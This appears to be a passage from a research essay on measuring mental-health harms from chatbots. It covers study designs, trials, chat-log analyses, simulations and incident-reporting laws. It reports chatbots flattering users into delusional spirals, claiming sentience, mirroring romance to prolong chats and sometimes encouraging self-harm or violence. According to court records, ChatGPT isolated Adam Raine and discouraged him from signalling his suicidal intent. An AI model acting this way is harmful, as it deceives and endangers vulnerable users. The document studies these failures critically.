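Individual cases often have several plausible causes. Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions, hallucinations and total insomnia. Her parents found thousands of messages from the previous three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a low fever and a week of cold symptoms, so doctors also investigated physical causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors concluded that a chatbot was one of several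 interacting factors, not the primary cause.

A chatbot can be a secondary cause of an episode and still be necessary for it. If a patient would have stayed well without either the drug or the chatbot alone, the episode is attributable to both. Doctors who decide that a chatbot was not the main cause have therefore not shown that the episode would have happened without it. To estimate whether it would have, researchers have to compare groups of people or periods of time.

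A case-control study starts with people who have come to harm and compares them with similar people who have not. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients with a first psychotic episode had used a chatbot for more than an hour a day, compared with 200 of 1,000 people of the same age, sex and neighborhood. The odds of heavy use are 300 to 700 among the patients and 200 to 800 among the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.7. Because first psychotic episodes are rare, this means heavy users were about 1.7 times as likely to have one.

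Heavy use might still be a result of the illness, since people who are becoming psychotic often sleep badly and withdraw from friends, which leaves them more time for a chatbot. Diel and colleagues cite several surveys that link problematic chatbot use with poor mental health, which have the same weakness. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring use well before the first symptoms. Logs would be preferable to recall, because patients and relatives looking for an explanation may remember chatbot use that others forget.

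Another design compares periods within one person's life. If a patient has relapsed three times, researchers can check whether chatbot use was heavier in the month before each relapse than in other months. Genes, childhood and long-standing illness stay the same, so they cannot explain the difference, but an event such as a breakup might lead to both heavier use and a relapse. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. Such data would suit this design well, particularly if the records gave exact dates for the first symptoms.

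Comparing rates before and after a model update avoids some of these problems, because a user's oncoming mania cannot cause OpenAI to release an update. If episodes rose among ChatGPT users just after an update but not among users of other chatbots, the update would be a likely cause. The data so far are too crude for this comparison. In the Vanderbilt study, 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But more than half of the study period also came after that date, the number of ChatGPT users was growing quickly, and OpenAI released the notoriously sycophantic update nearly a year later.

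*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 accounts submitted to the Human Line Project. In most accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this followed both the sycophantic update and a new feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier chats, but that it may only reflect growing use. The form could also have produced this pattern, because it collected responses from August 2025 to February 2026 and people tend to report recent events.

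Only a third of the same accounts mentioned an earlier mental illness, but the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people who described their own experience, 55% mentioned one. The lower figure therefore isn't good evidence that chatbots mostly harm healthy people.

A randomized trial would show most directly whether chatbots cause harm, because chance would decide who used one. It could work for common outcomes such as low mood, and the Danish team has suggested controlled experiments on how a chatbot's behavior affects psychiatric symptoms. Suicide in the general population is too rare for such a trial to be practical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change from a yearly rate of 9 per 100,000, researchers would need to follow about 17 million people in each group for a year. To detect a 1% change, they would need about 1.7 billion in each group,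 which is more than the number of people who use OpenAI's products.

### Evidence that chatbots prevent harm

Chatbots may also prevent some deaths and psychiatric crises, which a count of harms would leave out. Evidence of benefit has many of the same faults as evidence of harm and deserves the same scrutiny.

The Danish notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, seeking informal therapy or relieving loneliness. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. Benefit and harm can't be weighed by comparing the 32 with the 38 patients who had potentially harmful consequences, because staff probably recorded problems more often than successes, and a delusional crisis matters more than an evening of feeling less lonely. The researchers also could not tell whether the 32 would have done just as well without a chatbot.

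Satisfaction is weak evidence too. The American Psychological Association's 68% figure covers patients who felt "supported or validated", but a patient may feel both when a chatbot agrees that the neighbors are spying on them. The question about healthy coping skills is more informative because it concerns what patients did. But the psychologists were reporting what they had heard or noticed, and they did not compare these patients with similar ones who didn't use chatbots.

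Studies of chatbots built for mental health have so far produced little that applies to suicide or psychosis. Pinna, Galletta and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, tested whether students would use a support app and assessed changes only descriptively. One author is from the company Safespace Research. People often seek help when they feel worst and then improve on their own, so better moods after a few weeks would not show that an app worked unless a comparison group improved less.

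Diel and colleagues call early results from clinical trials promising but say that very little randomized research has confirmed the benefits. Østergaard is "not impressed" by the trials so far and wants chatbots to meet the same standard as other treatments. Even a good result for a specialized app would be weak evidence about ChatGPT, which most people use without supervision and for many other purposes.

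The benefit also depends on what a person would have done without the chatbot. Some of the digital psychiatry specialists surveyed by JMIR Publications argued that chatbots could reach people who will never have access to a trained clinician. Even a mediocre reply that gives the number of a crisis line might be valuable to someone with nobody to talk to at night, but it could delay help for someone who would otherwise have told a parent or a therapist. If chatbots caused 2,000 suicides a year in one group and prevented 2,000 in the other, the total among users would stay at 108,000. Lawsuits would not reveal the prevented deaths, because families could sue only over deaths that happened.

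## Long conversations and long-term use

Cumulative harm builds up over many conversations, none of which need look dangerous alone, so a count of bad replies can miss it entirely. Suppose a man discusses his physics theory with a chatbot every night for three months. Each reply is polite, mildly encouraging and within the company's rules, so a reviewer reading any one of them would approve it. By the end, the man believes he has overturned relativity, hardly sleeps, has stopped seeing his friends and needs hospital care.

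In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article by clinicians and researchers, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that risk often develops in this way. Compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people can do damage even if the chatbot never writes anything "unsafe". They object that most safety tests grade a single reply or a conversation of about five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. The formula for repeated risk has a similar weakness, since it treats conversations as independent and equally risky.

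### Adam Raine's conversations

Tuquero describes Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT from court records and transcripts his family provided. He began using it regularly in September 2024 for homework, asking about geometry, chemistry and college admissions, and later confided in it. One Saturday in March 2025 he wrote, "You're my only friend, to be honest." He added that his brother might be one too, but that his brother knew only what Adam chose to show him. According to court records, ChatGPT answered that his brother had met only that version of him, while it had seen "the darkest thoughts, the fear, the tenderness". His family's complaint alleges that he was spending about four hours a day on ChatGPT by that point, which was the month before he died.

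A check for dangerous content might well pass that reply, because it gives no instructions and does not mention self-harm. The reply looks much worse in the context of the preceding months, when a boy who had come to the chatbot for help with geometry was turning to it instead of his family.

Other replies would fail any review, if the lawsuit quotes them fairly. According to court records, Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT advised him not to, and proposed making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". His case therefore seems to combine gradual isolation with individual replies that were acute failures, and testing replies one at a time could have caught only those failures.

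OpenAI says the lawsuit quotes selected passages that need more context. It has given the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't yet tell how typical the published replies were. The company's count of more than 100 referrals to help is also hard to interpret without the transcripts. A test that grades replies one at a time would count every referral as a success. But Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Tuquero that naming a hotline and then continuing the conversation "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement and overdependence".

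### How harm could build up

The simplest mechanism is agreement that reinforces a belief. Imagine a user who thinks there is a 1% chance that his theory is right. He assumes that a chatbot endorses 60% of true theories and 40% of false ones, so an endorsement is 1.5 times as likely if the theory is true. If he treats each endorsement as new evidence, his odds grow by half every time:

odds after n endorsements = (1/99) × 1.5^n

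One endorsement from the chatbot barely raises his confidence in the theory, from 1% to 1.5%, but ten raise it to 37% and twenty to 97%. If the chatbot endorses everything, those twenty replies are not evidence of whether the theory is true.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops a fuller model of this kind, with simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Some spiraled even when they suspected the chatbot was flattering them and tried to allow for it. Extreme flattery was easier to detect, so a moderately sycophantic chatbot could be harder to guard against. The model shows that a spiral doesn't require mental illness or poor reasoning, but it can't show how often spirals happen, because real people also check facts, get bored and talk to their friends.

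A chatbot may replace some contact with friends. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 592 people discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. Afterward, the sycophantic group expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them than the neutral group did, by 0.18 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect.) They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. If someone skips a conversation with a friend for either reason, the friend loses a chance to disagree or to notice that something is wrong.

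Many chatbots save notes about a user and add them to the text the model works from in later conversations, so a belief can carry over from one chat to the next. *PersistBench* (2026), which tested this kind of memory, found that most models endorsed users' stored beliefs almost every time, with average failure rates above 90% on subjects from finance to ideology. Switching memory off reduced the failures substantially. Such tests are designed to provoke errors, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found a similar effect.

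Memory can also help. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that accurate memories corrected models' answers to 72–87% of moral questions and 38–43% of scientific ones. Challenging a user's mistake in one chat may also make a chatbot less sycophantic in later ones. In one memory system, the rate of sycophantic answers to moral questions was 16% if the chatbot had challenged the user's mistake in the earlier chat and 25% if it had supported it.

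Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, and its performance can decline as that text grows. Morrin, Au Yeung and their co-authors note that OpenAI has acknowledged this problem in ChatGPT. OpenAI has since reported improvements. Microsoft had encountered the problem by 2023, when its Bing chatbot crossed boundaries late in a long conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose. The company concluded that long conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone, and it temporarily capped their length.

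### Randomized trials

These mechanisms are plausible, but trials have mostly found small effects over a few weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to type or talk, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Those who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

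The trial's most troubling result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The link was strongest for dependence (a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness). But participants chose how long to chat, so a person whose month was going badly may have chatted more because of it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

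OpenAI's safety researchers got the idea from this trial to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea went no further until reports of severe harm emerged months later.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted one model's internal activity to make some versions friendlier and others colder. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The friendlier versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and keener on AI companionship in future. The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

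Participants who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, while those who discussed politics were better off than that group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations may have missed a benefit they could have had from discussing other topics. The comparison with the separate group is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial because people were not randomly assigned to that group.

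The researchers also found that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more developed this pattern. When the friendly version also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. Kirk and colleagues call these figures numbers needed to harm, but the pattern is a trend in people's ratings and falls far short of serious harm.

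Researchers can also test the effects of long-term use by interrupting it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than 30 AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, so companionship is unlikely to explain much of the effect. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot.

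Loneliness fell more among people who had had their accounts longer, although daily use made no difference. This fits a gradual change in habits, but early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways. Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, and some may have expected the break to make them more sociable.

The table gives the main results, including those from a three-week trial in which Ibrahim and colleagues compared different chatbot styles among 1,364 people.

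| Trial | Comparison | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | Friendly or cold chatbot | Emotional health 0.00, social health +0.04 (neither clearly different from zero) |
| Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | Emotional or political topics | Emotional health −0.06 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Satisfaction with social contact −0.20, time with others −0.03 (not clearly different from zero) |
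| Zhao and colleagues, 2 weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Loneliness −0.10, in-person contact +0.18, no clear change in broader well-being |

Companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or partners, have produced similarly modest results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people either chat with the companion Replika or play word games for three weeks. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports no overall effect among the trial's 183 participants. It also describes a six-week study in which a wellness chatbot improved students' well-being, and another in which texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot every day.

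Human trials also give less reason to worry about chatbot memory than the laboratory tests do. Kirk and colleagues found that access to earlier chats had no effect on emotional or social health. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind gave 992 people relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Several changes in how people saw the chatbot came mainly from repeated use, whether or not it remembered them.

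Longer studies only observe what people choose to do. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), published on an app maker's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that heavier users of companions spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. But earlier use did not directly predict later well-being, so it is unclear which came first.

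### What the trials could have missed

The trials involved much less use than the worst cases. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked to the chatbot for at most about three and a half hours over a month, while Adam Raine allegedly spent more time than that with ChatGPT in one day.

Averages can also hide rare harm. Suppose a month of use made 1 person in 1,000 much worse, by three standard deviations, and did not affect anyone else. The average would move by only 0.003 standard deviations, which no trial of this size could detect.

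Researchers also have to protect their participants. In a pilot for their five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotionally intense, and they changed its instructions to prevent this. They were right to do so, but the change removed a behavior that could contribute to cumulative harm. The null results are good evidence against large average effects from a few minutes of use a day over a few weeks, but weak evidence about someone in crisis who chats through the night.

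### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Logs from people who came to harm include the heavy use that trials leave out. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs from 19 users, some of which the Human Line Project supplied. A language model labeled 391,562 messages using 28 codes, such as whether a user expressed a delusion or a chatbot claimed to have feelings. On a sample of 560 labels, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

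The logs contained 4,761 conversations, or about 250 per person, and half had 14 messages or fewer. Software that rates each conversation separately, as Anthropic's did, would have spread a typical user's delusion across hundreds of ratings.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have both sent more of them and stayed longer.

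The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The chatbots discouraged violence after only 17% of these and encouraged it after about a third. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. Newer models may do better, but the data were too limited to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5.

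The 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues collected through the Human Line Project give a better idea of how long such problems take to emerge. In the 64 accounts that included a length of use, the median was 12 months. Much of that time may have been harmless, but a four-week trial would have ended long before many of these people developed problems.

Relatives and friends mentioned isolation in 84% of their accounts, compared with 31% of accounts by people describing their own experiences. People may fail to notice their own withdrawal, or those who become most isolated may be less likely to report it themselves. A health professional had seen the person in only 30% of all the accounts, so a search of medical records could have missed most of the group.

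### Simulated conversations

Simulations let researchers test long conversations without putting anyone at risk. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) is based on 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, sex and income, making 2,160 scenarios. It then wrote messages for a simulated user whose condition worsened in three to five stages.

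The researchers sent these messages to four models and collected 157,054 exchanges. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, classified each reply by whether it made further harm more or less likely. It rated 37% of replies as making harm more likely, 53% as making it less likely and 10% as doing neither, excluding replies to the opening messages, which showed no sign of crisis. The table shows the share rated as making harm more likely at different stages. Euryale is a model that hobbyists adapted for role play and companionship. Only the homicide scenarios had a fifth stage.

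| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 6.9% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.9% | 31.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.2% | 25.5% | 34.4% |
| Euryale | 54.9% | 60.5% | 86.5% |

GPT-5, Gemma and Llama did better at stage 4 than at stage 1, but the danger was also more obvious by then. An explicit threat is easier to recognize than a child calling a chatbot a secret best friend. The conversations also averaged only 18 exchanges, far fewer than in a spiral that lasts for weeks, so the improvement is limited evidence against the idea that safeguards weaken over time. Early failures may matter most for cumulative harm because the user still seems well. Even GPT-5 made matters worse in about a fifth of its stage 1 replies.

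Every scenario involved a growing crisis, and the researchers tested the models without the instructions that companies normally add, so the 37% is not an estimate of how often chatbots harm people. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, since it wrote the users' messages and a related model graded the replies.

The design also left out how harm would accumulate. The researchers wrote the users' messages in advance, so a simulated user deteriorated no matter what the chatbot replied. GPT-5-mini graded each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, so it couldn't penalize a chatbot for agreeing with the same delusion ten times in a row. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that tests should use long conversations like those of vulnerable people, which ordinary collections of chat logs don't capture.

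### Evidence against large cumulative effects

The best test of whether small influences add up comes from politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot. With some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point in a vote. One openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

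Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing. The researchers also used people's earlier chats to predict how many chances the chatbot would get to persuade them. The third of people predicted to give it the most chances had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third predicted to give it the fewest, but did not change their minds more. If the effects of repeated nudges reliably added up, the experiment should have shown at least some sign of it.

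The result applies only partly to vulnerable users, because the covert group had very little exposure to the argument. Four in ten people in that group never encountered it, and the average was two or three conversations in eight weeks, each typically containing only 54 words about basic income. The users in Moore and colleagues' logs raised their beliefs themselves, day after day, and the chatbot agreed with them instead of arguing. Their exposure was closer in intensity to the openly persuasive conversation, which had ten times the effect.

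Some persuasive effects also last long enough to accumulate. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favored it. About 60% of the resulting shift in opinion remained three weeks later. But chatbots can push people towards the truth too. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

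We also can't infer much about a person who is becoming manic from an average shift among ordinary voters. In both cases, though, a chatbot needs an opportunity to influence someone. Few people spend weeks discussing one belief with a chatbot, so delusions that build up over time are probably concentrated in a small group, with little effect on most other users.

Strong dependence may be uncommon too. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The bonds could be personally meaningful, but the studies did not establish that they were true psychological attachment or a behavioral addiction.

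### Following people over months

A suitable study would follow consenting people for months and record what happens to them outside the chat. In their viewpoint article, Morrin and colleagues propose that patients donate transcripts and let researchers link them to health records, which would show hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. Researchers could also ask people after a conversation how certain they feel of a belief and how strongly they want to continue chatting, then check how they slept that night. Transcripts alone would not be enough, because two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind.

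Such a study would need to focus on people at high risk. At the earlier hypothetical rate of 1 serious harm per 16,000 users a year, 100,000 ordinary users would produce only about six cases annually. If researchers instead followed 2,000 people who had recently recovered from psychosis, and 30% relapsed within a year, they could check 600 relapses to see whether heavier chatbot use came before the first symptoms. Morrin and colleagues also suggest supervised experiments with different chatbot settings, such as more or less sycophancy, which would help separate the chatbot's effect from that of the illness.

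Health records would be especially useful for people who drop out. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 183 of the 625 participants did not complete the final survey. If someone stops answering because they are in hospital, a linked health record would still show the outcome that the survey missed. Participants would have to enrol early, because someone who already believes a chatbot is sentient and under threat may not agree to share its messages.

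## Reports to authorities

A low public count would be better evidence of safety if companies had to tell a regulator about every serious harm they knew of. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report some incidents, but Booth points out that the EU law and California's main AI law require reports only of the most serious or safety-critical ones.

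The reporting duties are narrow, as an example shows. Suppose a 40-year-old man talks to a general-purpose chatbot every evening for months, mostly about everyday subjects, and never mentions suicide or violence. He gradually becomes convinced that the chatbot is revealing a hidden plan for his life, stops sleeping, and spends three weeks in hospital with psychosis. Would anyone have to report this to the authorities?

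### The European Union

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including a death or serious harm to a person's health, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

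The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. It gives them 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to mental or physical health. A reasonable suspicion that their model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Until the incident is resolved, they must send an update at least every four weeks.

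On this wording, the man's psychosis should be reportable. But the 15 days begin only when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The man may not think the chatbot did anything wrong, and Article 55 does not require his doctors to contact the company. Under the code, companies should tell users how to report an incident and check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, but a case that stayed private would not appear in any of these. The company would probably learn of it only if the man, a relative or a doctor reported it, or if its own software flagged the chats.

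A company might also argue that one psychotic episode is outside the code's purpose. The code requires every company to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It lists public mental health only among examples of other risks to consider. The argument looks weak because the reporting deadlines explicitly cover mental harm, but it could still influence what companies choose to report.

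Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody in the EU system has a mandate to combine or publish companies' reports, so some may have been filed without the public hearing about them. Even a published total could understate the number of people harmed, because a company may cover several similar incidents in one report if they happen close together.

The other duty, in Article 73, applies to "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says one aim is an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. Providers must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened once they establish a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Commission's *Article 73* page gives limits of 15 days for most incidents and 10 days for a death.

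Article 73 took effect on August 2, 2026, but it applies to almost nothing yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Under the amendments, companies that build both a chatbot and its underlying model will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Everyday conversation is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 73 would probably not cover the man's case even in 2028.

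### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The incidents are:

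- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) that results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. One man's psychosis is far below that threshold. Even an update that made a chatbot sycophantic and put 60 people in hospital would probably not qualify, because flattering users is not one of the things specified.

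The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature an annual summary without names.

California's SB 243 is more relevant because it covers companion chatbots. From July 1, 2027, their operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts and say how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. The office must publish the data. That count would not include the man in the example because he never mentioned suicide.

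The referral count would also be a poor measure of harm. By OpenAI's count, Adam Raine alone would have added more than 100 referrals to the total, as many as 100 people referred once each. A higher total could mean that more users were in distress, or that the chatbot had become better at recognizing distress.

New York's RAISE Act, which as amended largely follows SB 53, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's companion-chatbot law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, but it doesn't require them to report anything to the state.

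| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | From | Public? | The man's psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents | AI Office | August 2025 | No duty to publish | Probably, if the company finds out |
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authority or AI Office | December 2027 in practice | No duty to publish | Probably not |
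| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm and certain breaches or losses of control | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | Annual summary only | No |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators | Crisis referrals and procedures | Office of Suicide Prevention | July 2027 | Yes | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Incidents similar to SB 53's | State oversight office | January 2027 | No duty to publish reports | No |
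| New York, companion law | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | In force since November 2025 | Nothing to publish | No |

Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. Several US states have since considered or passed something weaker. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, counted 16 states with new chatbot laws by the end of July. Many state proposals follow SB 243, and a common provision is an annual report on safety measures and adverse incidents. The man's psychosis would have to be reported only if the state's definition of an adverse incident covered it and the company knew about it.

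Congress had passed no chatbot law by August. JCOTS summarizes four federal bills on matters such as age checks, crisis referrals and chatbots that pose as therapists. None of the summaries mentions a duty to report harm. One bill would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect children's mental health, but would also block state laws on the same subjects.

Makers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. This rule could cover a chatbot sold as a treatment. But Mengesha and colleagues note that, as of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder, and people who confide in ChatGPT are using a general-purpose product.

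### How drug safety collects cases

Drug companies have much broader duties. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction to its drug must report it to the FDA within 15 days. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event, without proof that the drug caused the event. Doctors and patients can also report, but US law generally doesn't require them to.

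Even this system misses most cases. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions reported to authorities with those researchers found by more thorough methods, such as following patients or searching patients' medical notes. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was lower, at 85%.

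At the overall median, each report stands for about 17 reactions. If the same share of chatbot harms were documented, the 50 documented harms in the earlier hypothetical year would imply about 830 actual harms, or 1 per 960,000 users. If 98% of harms went undocumented, they would imply 2,500. Both estimates are far below the 50,000 implied if only 1 harm in 1,000 is documented.

Chatbot harms are probably harder to detect than drug reactions, though. A doctor who sees a rash can check what drugs the patient is taking and knows where to report a suspected reaction. But patients' notes seldom mention chatbots, and most doctors have no similar authority to which they can report chatbot harms. The 6% reporting rate for drug reactions is therefore probably too high an estimate for psychosis linked to a chatbot. It may be less of an overestimate for suicides that leave a long chat log and lead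 to a lawsuit.

### How vehicle safety collects crashes

Road deaths are much easier to count. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has used police reports, death certificates and other state records to compile every known fatal crash on public roads since 1975, and it misses very few. But *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2010* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2015) estimates that police never hear of about 24% of crashes that injure someone and 60% of those that only damage property.

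| Event | Share unreported | Actual events per report |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse drug reactions (median) | 94% | 17 |
| Particular serious drug reactions (median) | 85% | 7 |
| US crashes with damage only | 60% | 2.5 |
| US crashes with an injury | 24% | 1.3 |

Since 2021 the agency has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. Companies must generally report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the outcome was serious enough, for example if someone died or went to hospital. They don't have to decide whether the system was at fault, and the agency publishes the reports with some details removed. The order covers Tesla's Autopilot, but ChatGPT had no similar compulsory public reporting when Altman compared the two.

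Someone may have used a chatbot for a year before an episode, so a 30-second window would not work. But a rule could use facts that are easy to check, such as a hospital admission for psychosis in someone who had used a chatbot for more than two hours a day during the previous month. The reports would include many coincidences, as crash reports do, and investigators could look for a cause later.

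### What reports can and cannot reveal

Voluntary reports are good at revealing new kinds of harm. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride reported in a short letter to the *Lancet* that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had severe birth defects, compared with about 1.5% of babies in general. The defects were so unusual that a few cases were enough to suggest a problem. Psychosis is much more common, and hundreds of thousands of chatbot users would have a first episode each year even without chatbots. But a belief that a chatbot has become conscious and chosen the user for a mission is distinctive, which is partly why a small number of reports in 2025 drew doctors' attention.

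Drug-safety analysts also look for patterns in the reports themselves. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about one chatbot, 60 of which describe psychosis, and 4,000 reports about all others, 80 of which do. The shares are 6% and 2%, so the proportional reporting ratio is

(60 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (80 ÷ 4,000) = 3

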